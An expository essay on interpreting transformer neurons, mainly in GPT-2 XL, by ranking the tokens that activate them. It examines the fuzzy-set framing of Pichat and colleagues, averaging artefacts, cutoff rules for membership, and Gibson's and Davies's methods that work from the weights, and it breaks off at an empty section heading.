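# Interpreting transformer neurons through the tokens that activate them

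## Neurons, activations and the extension of a category

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block (or multilayer perceptron, MLP), which works on each position separately. Researchers usually call the hidden units of the feed-forward block the model's neurons. At each position in a text, a neuron outputs one number, its activation.

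Interpretability researchers study how these internal numbers relate to the text. A simple way to start is to run the model over a large body of text, record where one neuron's activation is high, and list the tokens (words or fragments of words) at those places. If the list includes Monday, Tuesday and Friday, they might guess that the neuron has something to do with days of the week. The neuron then looks like a category whose members are the listed tokens. A group around Michael Pichat at Neocognition, which studies language models with concepts from cognitive psychology, has taken this comparison furthest. Most of its vocabulary, including "extension" and "core tokens" as terms for what activates a neuron, comes from the group's preprints, beginning with Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*.

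OpenAI gave one motive for describing neurons when it announced *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in 2023: a model's outputs may not show whether it relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception, so researchers look inside the model. People can read the tokens that activate a neuron, but they can't interpret its weights by looking at them. The same reasoning guided earlier work on images. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, refer to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who searched for the input that activates a given neuron most strongly. Work on language models increased the scale. In the work OpenAI announced, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which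 has about five times as many parameters.

### Tokens and embeddings

GPT-2 XL is the largest of the four GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes all four. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by present standards, but researchers still often study its neurons because OpenAI published their recorded activations.

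The model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. The procedure for building the vocabulary starts from the 256 possible byte values and merges frequent sequences into longer units, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. Plain merging wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

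Because of the exception for spaces, the same word can be a different token when a space comes before it. In the documentation of Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, "Hello" at the start of a text is entry 15496, and "Hello" with a space before it is entry 18435. Many words appear in several versions, with and without a space or a capital letter, and each version counts separately as a possible member of a neuron's category.

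A token is also different from its occurrences. If the word "dog" appears three times in a passage, each time after a space, those are three occurrences of one token. A neuron has an activation at each occurrence, and the three values will usually differ. Researchers average the activations over a token's recorded occurrences to give the token a single value, its mean activation.

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In GPT-2 XL the list has 1,600 numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in 1,600-dimensional space. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

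### How a neuron computes its activation

The feed-forward block of each layer in GPT-2 XL expands the 1,600 numbers at a position to 6,400 and then compresses them to 1,600 again. The 6,400 intermediate values are the activations of the layer's neurons. With 48 layers that makes 307,200 neurons. For each of them the formula is

activation = GELU(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of 1,600 numbers that enters the block at that position. The neuron's weights, w, are another 1,600 numbers, one for each entry of x. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bias b is a single number that shifts the total up or down. Training fixes w and b, so only x varies from one occurrence to the next.

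In the first layer, x contains more than the token's embedding. The model first adds a position embedding, which depends on the token's place in the text. The attention block then computes another 1,600 numbers from this position and the ones before it, and the model adds these too. Finally, a step called layer normalization rescales the sum. Even the earliest neurons therefore receive a mixture of the token, its place and the preceding text, so "bank" after "river" gives a different x from "bank" after "savings". The text that follows has no effect, because attention in GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier positions.

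From the second layer on, x also includes what the earlier feed-forward blocks have added. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, write the sum in the same form but treat its inputs as the activations of neurons in the previous layer. This is a simplification, because a neuron's activation reaches the next layer only after a second set of weights has spread it over the 1,600 shared numbers, where it mixes with everything else.

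GELU, the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, is the activation function, the last step that turns the weighted sum into the output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most z. They arrived at it by imagining a random switch that keeps the input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. The average outcome is z·Φ(z). A large positive sum passes almost unchanged, and a large negative one shrinks to nearly nothing.

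In a toy example from Feucht and Bau, x is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and a neuron has the weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) and no bias. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. They apply ReLU, an older function that keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero, so the neuron outputs 0.666. GELU would give about 0.50. A second neuron has the weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92) and a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU turns into exactly 0 and GELU into about −0.004.

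That small remainder matters for the idea of a category. With ReLU, one could call a neuron inactive whenever its output is zero. GELU has no such natural boundary, because its output falls to about −0.17 when the sum is near −0.75 and returns towards zero for lower sums. Values near zero also depend on the software, since GPT-2 computes GELU by an approximation and OpenAI recorded the published activations with a slightly different one. According to OpenAI's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the discrepancy in GPT-2 small has a median of 0.009 and exceeds 0.17 in one case in a thousand. Errors of that size hardly affect a token with a mean activation of 2, but they could move a token across a boundary drawn close to zero.

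### Intension and extension

Logicians distinguish a category's intension, the property or properties a thing must have to belong, from its extension, the set of things that do belong. The intension of "day of the weekend" is, roughly, being a day on which most offices and schools close, and its extension is Saturday and Sunday. "Day whose English name begins with S" has the same extension but a different intension. A property determines which things have it, but different properties can produce the same list, so inferring a property from a list of tokens is less secure than reasoning the other way.

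Pichat and colleagues apply the distinction between extension and intension to neurons. The candidate members of a neuron's category are the tokens of the vocabulary, and activation measures how far each token belongs. The extension is the set of tokens that activate the neuron sufficiently. The intension, which they also call "comprehension", is whatever property unites those tokens, if there is one. This property is not labeled in the network, so a person or another model has to propose it after looking at the list of tokens.

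*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) includes a test that treats a proposed description as the claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that refer to a certain concept. In logical terms, the extension of the proposed intension must exactly match the neuron's actual extension. The members of these extensions are whole strings of text, which makes the test somewhat more demanding than a comparison with a list of single tokens.

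Membership by degree departs from the classical view, in which a thing either meets a category's definition or doesn't. Pichat and colleagues draw support from Eleanor Rosch's psychological work of the 1970s, which suggested that people sort things by their likeness to a typical example, or prototype, so that some members are better examples than others. Members need not share a feature. If the prototype has features 1, 2, 3 and 4, one thing with features 1 and 2 and another with features 3 and 4 can both belong. A neuron's extension could be of this kind, in which case a search for one property common to all its tokens would fail even though the category is real.

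Whether activation correctly measures a token's degree of membership in a category is a separate question. Pichat and colleagues point to neurons that Bills and colleagues found to respond to repeated tokens, with activation rising as the repetition gets stronger. This is a favourable case because one can count repetitions without measuring the neuron's activation. Most neurons have no such scale, so equating their activation with degree of membership is closer to a convention than to a finding.

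### Fuzzy sets and core-tokens

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy set theory, the mathematics of graded membership, in 1965. An ordinary set gives each candidate a membership of 0 or 1, while a fuzzy set also allows any value in between. The support of a fuzzy set consists of all candidates with a membership above 0, and its core consists of all candidates with a membership of exactly 1. For a chosen value alpha, the alpha-cut consists of all candidates whose membership is at least alpha.

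Activations do not fit this scheme as they stand, because they can exceed 1 and fall below 0. One simple remedy is to set negative values to 0 and divide the others by the neuron's highest mean activation. For an invented neuron and a vocabulary of five tokens, the result might look like this:

| Token | Mean activation | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tuesday | 1.6 | 0.8 |
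| week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| calendar | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| spoon | −0.1 | 0 |

The support contains every token except "spoon", and the core contains only "Monday". The alpha-cut at 0.5 contains "Monday" and "Tuesday", and lowering alpha to 0.25 adds "week". The researcher's choice of alpha therefore partly determines whether the category is "days" or "something to do with the calendar".

Pichat and colleagues define a category's extension as the elements whose activation is positive and exceeds a specified threshold. They refer to the alpha-cut in this definition. In *The Process of Categorical Clipping at the Core of the Genesis*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) speak more loosely of the tokens for which the neuron is "(sufficiently) activated". Neither definition gives a value for the threshold.

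In practice, the group ranks tokens by their mean activation for each neuron and calls the top 100 its core-tokens. Despite their name, these have little in common with the core of a fuzzy set, which under the rescaling above is normally a single token. Every neuron has 100 core-tokens, about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, even if the hundredth barely activates it or the neuron has no recognisable category. The group's studies of core-tokens cover the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, which contain 12,800 neurons, about 4 percent of the model's total.

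### Likeness between tokens, and neurons with several meanings

Activation relates a token to a neuron. It does not tell how alike two tokens are, and two tokens with the same activation may have nothing else in common. For likeness, researchers generally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. In two dimensions, take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). Their product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With (−4, 3) instead of v the product is 0, because the arrows stand at a right angle. With (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, the similarity is −1. And with (6, 8) it is 1, although that vector is twice as long as u, since only direction counts.

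Pichat and colleagues compare tokens mainly by their embeddings in GPT-2 XL, the same model whose neurons they study. A token's embedding is the same in every context, so "bank" has one embedding for both rivers and money, whereas its mean activation is calculated from occurrences in real sentences. Two tokens with dissimilar embeddings may therefore activate the same neuron because of something their surrounding text has in common.

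The tokens that activate a neuron may also have no shared reason for doing so. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. Feucht and Bau report that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, found neurons in early layers that activate on a number of rare multi-token sequences. In middle layers, Gurnee and coauthors found neurons that follow a single feature of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. This is a problem for a study of the first two layers, where polysemantic neurons might be common. It is also a problem for lists of single tokens, which show only fragments of what activates a neuron that responds to a sequence.

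The definition includes the word "apparently" because, as OpenAI noted, a neuron that seems to stand for many concepts might instead represent one that humans do not understand or have no word for. Pichat and colleagues likewise allow for "alien-like" categories with no human counterpart. Such a category can look the same as a mixture of several human ones on a list of activating tokens.

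## From recorded activations to a ranked list of tokens

To rank tokens by their mean activation, researchers run texts through the model and record the neuron's activation at each position. They sort the recorded values by token, average them within each token and keep the tokens with the highest averages. With invented numbers for four tokens, the result might be:

| Token | Recorded activations | Mean | Rank |
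|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.4, 1.6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Easter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| meeting | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| the | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.0 | 4 |

To write this as a formula, let a_j(i) be the activation of neuron j at occurrence i, O(t) the set of recorded occurrences of token t, and n(t) their number. The mean activation is

m_j(t) = (1/n(t)) · Σ a_j(i), summed over all i in O(t)

The rank r_j(t) is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher mean than t. The core, in the usage of Pichat and colleagues, is then

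C_j = { t : r_j(t) ≤ 100 }

A tie for the hundredth place needs an extra rule. A token that never occurs in the recorded texts has no mean, so it can't enter the core however strongly the neuron would respond to it. The formula also doesn't account for how often a token occurs or how much its activations vary. "Easter" ranks second in the table with only one occurrence, and the 0.4 for "meeting" comes mostly from a single high value.

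### OpenAI's records of GPT-2 XL

The group's core-tokens come from activations that OpenAI recorded for its 2023 work on describing neurons. According to Pichat and colleagues, Bills and his coauthors randomly sampled token sequences from the internet text used to train GPT-2 XL, ran the model over them, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. GPT-4 then described each neuron based on the five sequences with the highest activations.

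OpenAI published part of this material for each neuron. According to its notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a neuron's record contains the sequences that activate it most, random samples from several quantiles of activation, a completely random sample and basic statistics. A separate file lists the tokens with the highest average activations, along with those averages.

Pooling the sequences in a neuron's record would bias the averages, because the record contains far more high activations than ordinary text does. A token that reaches 5 in one text out of ten thousand and stays near 0 in the rest would look like a strong member of the category if that one text made up a large part of the pool. Only the completely random sample avoids this bias.

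OpenAI's notes don't give a minimum number of occurrences for a token to enter the list of averages, and they don't mention counts alongside the averages. This could matter a great deal for rare tokens. If a token's activations vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of the recorded mean is 1/√n(t), which is 0.05 for 400 occurrences, 0.5 for four and 1 for one. Many tokens in the vocabulary may occur only a handful of times. Some of these will have a high mean by luck, and a ranking brings them to the top.

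The simplest remedy is to leave out tokens with fewer than, for example, 20 occurrences. A gentler remedy is to divide the sum of a token's activations by n(t) + k instead of n(t), which lowers the mean most for tokens with few occurrences. With k = 10, a token that occurs once with an activation of 3.0 scores 3/11, or about 0.27, while a token that occurs 100 times with a mean of 1.0 scores 100/110, or about 0.91. Both remedies require the count n(t) for each token. Pichat and colleagues mention neither remedy in their account of how they chose the core-tokens, so some of the odder entries in their lists could be due to sampling noise.

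### The core of layer 0, neuron 0

The numbering of layers and neurons starts from zero, so layer 0, neuron 0 is the first neuron of the first layer. In an appendix to their October 2024 paper, Pichat and colleagues give those of its core-tokens that have the same mean activation, to two decimal places, as a neighbour in the ranking. The table shows some of them:

| Mean activation | Core-tokens |
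|---|---|
| 1.64 | Mahar, Buch, Mahm |
| 1.67 | Prague, McCull, Miz |
| 1.73 | rences, MG, Memphis, thread |
| 1.79 | Oz, Main, Meng |
| 1.92 | Moj, Shows, settings |
| 2.04 | Scenes, scene, RM |
| 2.11 | me, threads, mA |
| 2.45 | Meyer, Manson |

About half of the tokens in the appendix's list for this neuron begin with M, including "Me" with and without a space before it, "me", "My" and "MY". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons that respond to a token's initial letter, so a preference for M is plausible. But it would not explain "uploads", "posts", "archives" and "venues", which suggest websites and events, or "Prague" and "Nebraska", which suggest neither. It is hard to tell from this list alone what the neuron responds to.

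The ranking is also less precise than it looks. Of the 99 pairs of neighbours among neuron 0's 100 tokens, 45 tie to two decimal places. Pichat and colleagues counted an average of about 47 ties per neuron in layer 0 and 35 in layer 1. The tied tokens of neuron 0 have mean activations between 1.63 and 2.45, and 99 equal steps across that interval would be about 0.008 each. If a token occurs 100 times and its activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean has a typical error of 0.05, about six times the size of one step. "Meyer" probably activates the neuron more than "Mahar", but there is little reason to believe the same of "Prague" and "Buch". Chance may determine which tokens near the hundredth place belong to the core.

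Other lists are easier to read. For neuron 16 of the same layer, the appendix gives the third person singular verbs "generates", "listens", "behaves", "opens" and "begins", with activations around 3. The list also includes "overwhel", "convin" and "retrie", which could be the beginnings of similar verbs split by the tokenizer, such as "overwhelms", "convinces" and "retrieves". But the activation at "overwhel" depends only on that token and the text before it, and the word could still turn out to be "overwhelming". The neuron may activate because the earlier text makes a singular verb likely, or it may respond to the fragment regardless of what came before. We can't tell which from the average over all occurrences of "overwhel".

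### What an average hides

Some neurons respond to a token only in a certain context. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples that Bills and his coauthors found in GPT-2 XL. One neuron activates on "together", but only after "get". Another activates on "had" when the sentence is hypothetical or describes how things might have gone differently. Some neurons respond to certain words only at the beginning of a text, and others activate where the next token is likely to be "from", whatever the current token is.

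A toy case shows what happens to such a neuron in the ranking. Suppose "together" occurs 1,000 times in the recorded texts, 50 of them after "get". The neuron's activation is 6.0 in those 50 places and 0 everywhere else. The token "gather" occurs 200 times and always gets 0.8. The means are

- together: (50 × 6.0 + 950 × 0)/1,000 = 0.3
- gather: (200 × 0.8)/200 = 0.8

If the hundredth token in the ranking has a mean activation of 0.5, "gather" is in the core and "together" is not, even though the neuron responds by far most strongly to "get together". In general, if a fraction p of a token's occurrences are in the right context, and the activation is A there and 0 elsewhere, the token's mean is p·A. With A = 6.0 and a cutoff of 0.5, "together" is in the core only if more than one in twelve of its occurrences follows "get".

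Averaging can also put a token in the core for a misleading reason. If a fifth of the occurrences of "together" followed "get", the mean would be 1.2 and "together" would rank above "gather". A reader would then naturally conclude that the neuron responds to "together" in general, and nothing in the list would correct the mistake. If the activation depends entirely on a different token, the list may not help at all. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also describes neurons that respond when the previous token contains a comma. Almost any token can follow a comma, so the core of such a neuron would mostly contain tokens that follow commas unusually often.

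Bills and his coauthors used this weakness by comparing their descriptions of neurons with token baselines, which try to explain a neuron's activations by the current token alone. In its contribution notes, OpenAI credits Dan Mossing with finding many non-trivial neurons this way, including "simile" neurons. OpenAI also published a collection of neurons that its descriptions explained well but the token baselines did not.

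Pichat and colleagues acknowledge that averaging removes the effect of context, which they call a limitation. They still consider it the better choice for studying a neuron's extension, because they think the few sequences with the highest activations show only a small subcategory of what the neuron responds to. In the toy case, the top five sequences could all contain "get together" and none contain "gather". A list of 100 tokens covers more of the category. Pichat and colleagues add that a token with a high mean activation is less sensitive to context, so it is a more dependable member of the category.

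The second argument holds only under a condition. If a token's mean activation is m and its highest activation is M, then the share of its occurrences with an activation above some lower value c must be at least

(m − c)/(M − c)

Suppose a token's mean activation is 1.7, about the value for "Prague" on neuron 0, and c is 0.5. If the neuron never exceeds 3 on that token, at least 1.2/2.5, or 48 percent, of the token's occurrences have activations above 0.5, so the token activates the neuron in many contexts. If the neuron sometimes reaches 10, the guaranteed share drops to 1.2/9.5, or about 13 percent. A high mean therefore supports the group's view only if we also know the token's highest activation or, better, the full distribution of its activations.

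### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

The group restricted its studies to the earliest layers, but context can matter there too. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found neurons for features of the context in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, without searching a large body of text for high activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had located such neurons in the middle layers of the seven models they examined.

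The method begins with attention, because a first-layer neuron can receive information about other tokens only through the attention block. This block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every position up to the current one a positive score, then divides each score by the sum of them all to get weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each token's contribution by its weight and adds up the results. Because of the division, each token's weighted contribution depends on all the other tokens up to the current position, so one generally can't compute it from the model's parameters alone.

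Some heads, however, spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens are there. The sum by which they divide has many small terms, so it changes little from one ordinary text to the next. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and from then on treated it as a constant. This made it possible to combine six of the heads in the first layer and write their effect on neuron j's weighted sum, before the activation function, approximately as

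Σ pos(i) · c_j(x_i)

Here x_i is the token at position i, pos(i) is the weight of that position, and c_j(t) is the fixed amount that token t contributes to neuron j. Each token in the surrounding text now adds or subtracts its own amount. If "London" contributes 3 and its position has a weight of 0.01, it adds only 0.03, so the neuron's response depends on the sum of many such contributions.

Gibson kept the current token fixed at "the" and ranked the whole vocabulary by c_j(t). For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "UK", "London", "favour", "centre" and "whilst". The lowest include "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A list of core-tokens could easily miss this, because the words that matter are spread over the preceding text and the neuron may respond at an ordinary word like "the", where its average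 mixes British and American passages.

Gibson's method is itself approximate. Its simplified attention typically moves about 5 percent of the weight to the wrong positions. The sum that Gibson treats as constant can also be far off in texts with an unusual proportion of common function words, such as computer programs. Although the search found hundreds of neurons, Gibson had set the threshold to select at least 100, so the number doesn't show how common they are. GPT-2 XL may also differ from GPT-2 Small. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that neurons in the first layer respond to the current token alone.

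### The choice of texts

If context affects a neuron's activation, the average for a token depends on the contexts in the recorded texts. In a collection of recipes, where "together" mostly follows "mix" or "stir", perhaps 2 percent of its occurrences follow "get". The mean for the toy neuron would be 0.12. In a collection of personal letters, the share might be 20 percent and the mean 1.2. With the same cut at 0.5, the token would be in the core for the letters but not for the recipes, although the neuron's weights are the same. Likewise, the average of Gibson's neuron 704 at "the" should be higher in British newspapers than in American ones.

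Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues warned about this early on in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an older transformer from Google that, unlike GPT-2, uses the text on both sides of a token. They found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could make it appear to encode one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the texts, since any common collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They studied whole sentences and a different kind of model, so their results don't show how much a list of average activations in GPT-2 XL would change from one collection to another, but their explanation about the texts still applies to such a list.

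Some of the neurons identified in Gibson's more recent study had not activated on the calibration text, and some respond to properties that this text did not have. Recording activations on that text alone would have given no sign of what these neurons do. One text is an extreme case, and OpenAI's random sample of internet text is far more varied. But internet text has its own proportions of news, forums and program code, and these affect a neuron's core.

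One could test this directly by computing the core on two different collections of texts and counting the shared tokens. An overlap of 95 out of 100 would mean that the choice of texts hardly matters for that neuron, while an overlap of 30 would mean that the list depends on the texts as much as on the neuron. Pichat and colleagues use only OpenAI's recordings, so their results don't include this comparison.

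### Lists of tokens from the weights alone

It is also possible to rank tokens without running any text through the model. OpenAI published lists of this kind next to its averages, and its notes, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces them, define two different weights between a token and a neuron. In simplified notation they are

input weight = e_t · (g ⊙ w_j)

output weight = v_j · (f ⊙ e_t)

Here e_t is the token's embedding, and w_j contains neuron j's input weights. Its output weights, v_j, determine how its activation changes the 1,600 shared numbers that later layers use. The scales of the layer normalizations before the feed-forward block and at the end of the model are g and f, respectively, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so e_t appears in both formulas.

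A high input weight means that the token's own embedding tends to activate the neuron. A high output weight means that the neuron, once active, makes the model more likely to predict the token. The tokens with high input weights can be entirely different from those with high output weights. For example, if we leave out normalization and use embeddings with only two numbers, (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "leash", a neuron with w = (0, 2) and v = (3, 0) has an input weight of 2 for "leash" and 0 for "dog". Its output weight is 0 for "leash" and 3 for "dog", so it activates on "leash" and promotes "dog". Only the input weights correspond to the extension of the neuron's category, and even they don't account for the token's position or anything that attention and earlier layers add.

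Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, computed a similar map for Llama 3.1 8B, using a different combination of weights. The feed-forward block of this model has two sets of input weights for each neuron. The neuron's activation is

SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

where SiLU is a function shaped much like GELU. The weights g_j form part of the gate projection, and the weights u_j form part of the up-projection. Davies took u_j and multiplied it by the language-modelling head, the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token. The scores became probabilities, as they do when the model predicts the next token. This took less than eight seconds for all 458,752 neurons on one graphics card.

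To find the best neuron for a given token, Davies divided the token's probability by the average probability of the neuron's top 100 tokens. The best neuron for "dog" was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, whose other top tokens include "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. For "California" it was neuron 313 in layer 32, whose other top tokens include "Sacramento" and "LA".

This calculation doesn't establish that the word "dog" activates the first of these neurons. Davies combined the neuron's input weights with a matrix that the model uses for its output, so a high score for "dog" means that u_j · x will be large when x already points in the direction from which the model would predict "dog". That could happen at "My favourite animal is a", where the word has not yet occurred. The calculation also doesn't show whether the neuron promotes "dog", because it leaves out the weights through which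 the neuron affects later layers.

Davies tested promotion separately by clamping the neurons, which means fixing their values regardless of the text. After "My favourite animal is", strong positive values of the "dog" neuron raised the probability of "dog" to over 0.9, and strong negative values lowered it to zero. Davies also fixed the neuron at 145 in the version of the model that Meta tuned to follow instructions, then asked the model for its favourite animal. All the answers were about dogs, though one described a breed that doesn't exist.

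The "California" neuron had the opposite effect. When Davies clamped it at a strong negative value, the probability of "California" after "I live in" rose to nearly 1. The up-projection weights had helped locate a neuron with a strong influence on the right token, but the direction of that influence also depends on the gate and the neuron's output weights. The clamped values ranged from −500 to 500, and Davies calls 145 "arbitrarily high", so the experiments show what the neurons can do when clamped but not how much they contribute in ordinary text.

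Davies also compared the original model with the instruction-tuned version and found that 75.4 percent of the neurons kept the same top token. This shows that tuning changed the weights only moderately. It is no evidence that the top tokens are meaningful, because a neuron could also keep a meaningless one. The method was less exact for less common subjects. A search for "Dumbledore" led to a neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but never about Dumbledore.

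Such a map may not help much with the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that projecting internal quantities onto the vocabulary only approximates what the final layer could decode from them. Both of Davies's examples come from the last quarter of the model, close to that final layer. McCormick (2025) compared the vocabulary with vectors that describe what attention heads look for and found few meaningful matches in a "baseball" example. For the first layer, OpenAI's input weights are the more suitable corpus-free list, because a token's embedding goes directly into the input of the feed-forward block there. Comparing that list with the core would help separate tokens that activate a neuron by themselves from tokens whose high average comes from their context.

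## Where to draw the line of membership

A ranking of tokens by mean activation has no natural cutoff. Researchers who want to treat part of it as the members of a category need a rule for where to stop, and the same neuron can look narrow or broad depending on the rule.

### Five membership rules

Under the most inclusive rule, every token with a positive mean activation is a member. If m_j(t) is again the mean activation of token t for neuron j, the extension is

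E_j = { t : m_j(t) > 0 }

A token with a mean of 0.01 then belongs as much as a token with a mean of 3, and small recording errors can decide the cases near zero. To avoid this, one can require a fixed value c, the same for every neuron:

E_j = { t : m_j(t) ≥ c }

This rule makes sense only if an activation of 1 means as much for one neuron as for another, and there is little reason to think it does. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights would double its activations without changing the model's output. With GELU, the same change would not preserve the output exactly, though it would come very close when the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, including the bias, is large and positive.

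A fixed rank k does not depend on the neuron's scale:

E_j = { t : r_j(t) ≤ k }

Here r_j(t) is the token's rank. Apart from ties, every neuron gets the same number of members. Pichat and colleagues use this rule with k = 100 to select their core-tokens.

A share s of the neuron's own maximum is also independent of scale, but the number of members can vary:

E_j = { t : m_j(t) ≥ s · M_j }

M_j is the highest mean activation of any token for neuron j. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied a version of this rule to an image classifier. For each neuron, they took images with at least 80 percent of the maximum activation as positive examples and images with at most 20 percent as negative examples, and left out the rest. One neuron had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples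 started at 8.72 and its negative examples ended at 2.18. They call these cut-offs ad hoc. One weakness of the rule is that a single input sets the maximum. If one more image had produced an activation of 21.8, the cut-off for positive examples would have risen to 17.44, and that image would have been the only positive example.

The percentile rule begins with occurrences instead of tokens. One chooses a fraction q and looks for the value b_j that this fraction of the recorded activations reaches:

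(1/N) · #{ i : a_j(i) ≥ b_j } = q

N is the number of recorded occurrences, a_j(i) is the activation at occurrence i, and # stands for "the number of". With q = 0.05, the top 5 percent of occurrences count as active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes this as the usual way to turn activations into ones and zeros. The paper calls the fraction α, but this is a share of the inputs, not the degree of membership that alpha denotes in an alpha-cut.

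Membership also depends on how many of a token's occurrences must be active. One could be enough, or the rule could require at least half. Suppose the recordings for the toy neuron that responds to "together" after "get" contain 10,000 occurrences in all. The 50 occurrences of "get together" have an activation of 6.0, so they are exactly the top 0.5 percent. If one active occurrence is enough, "together" is a member and "gather" is not, although "gather" has the higher mean. If at least half must be active, neither is a member.

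How much the rules differ depends on the neuron. Imagine two neurons with recordings for just five tokens each. Neuron A has the mean activations 3.0, 2.8, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and neuron B has 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Three of the rules give these numbers of members:

| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Top three tokens | 3 | 3 |
| Mean activation of at least 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| At least half the neuron's maximum | 3 | 5 |

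Neuron A's activations have a wide gap between 2.7 and 0.4, and any reasonable cutoff falls within it. Neuron B's activations have no such gap, so its category can contain all five tokens, three of them or none, depending on the cutoff. Taking the top three tokens for each neuron makes the two look equally selective, even though the activations for neuron B's third and fourth tokens differ by only 0.1.

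### Why the top 100 is not an alpha-cut

Pichat and colleagues define a neuron's extension by an alpha-cut but select its core-tokens by rank. In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, they explain that tokens with little or no activation are less relevant at first because they "fall partially outside the extension of the category". But they state no threshold, so readers can't tell whether the hundredth token falls inside the extension or whether the next thousand do too.

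An alpha-cut also depends on how one normalises the activations. Dividing by each neuron's own maximum turns the alpha-cut into the share-of-maximum rule, while dividing by the highest mean activation in the layer turns it into the fixed-value rule. If A and B were the only neurons in a layer, that highest mean activation would be 3.0, and neuron B's strongest token would have a membership of 0.3. With alpha at 0.5, neuron B would then have no members, compared with five when dividing by its own maximum.

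A fixed rank corresponds to a different alpha for each neuron. If we normalise by the neuron's own maximum, the alpha that would select its top k tokens is

alpha_j = (mean activation of the k-th token) / M_j

Taking the top five tokens implies an alpha of 0.3/3.0 = 0.10 for neuron A and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for neuron B. The published core-tokens of layer 0, neuron 0 give a rough estimate for a real neuron. They include tokens with means of 1.63 and 2.45, so the weakest has a mean of at most 1.63 and the strongest at least 2.45. The implied alpha is therefore at most about 0.67, and for another neuron it could be 0.2 or 0.9. A fixed cutoff of 2.5 would keep the singular verbs among neuron 16's core-tokens, which have means around 3, but exclude every token that the group's appendix lists for neuron 0.

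The top 100 can be an alpha-cut if we define membership by rank. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did something similar for neurons in image models. They noted that it isn't clear how many images should count as examples of a neuron's concept and that the number could vary between neurons, so they gave each image a probability of belonging instead of setting a firm boundary. The probability fell linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and was 0 for all others. If we read these probabilities as degrees of membership, the top 100 is the alpha-cut at 0.97 for every neuron. Applied to tokens, though, this method gives the fiftieth token the same degree of membership in every neuron, whether its activation is 3 or 0.03. This conflicts with the group's idea that activation measures how far a token belongs.

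A core of 100 tokens also suits some categories better than others. The names of the days, with and without a leading space and including common abbreviations, might account for thirty tokens. A neuron that responded perfectly to days of the week would then have about seventy other core-tokens, and a reader could wrongly conclude that its category was muddled. English has far more than 100 verbs in the third person singular, so the core of a neuron for such verbs would be only a sample of its extension.

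Some regularities follow from the membership rule alone. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons with 100 core-tokens each, which makes 640,000 places, so the average token appears in the core of 12.7 neurons per layer. The average would be the same in an untrained network. Any claim about how many neurons share a token, or how large categories are, has to account for these effects of the rule.

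### Correlations within a truncated list

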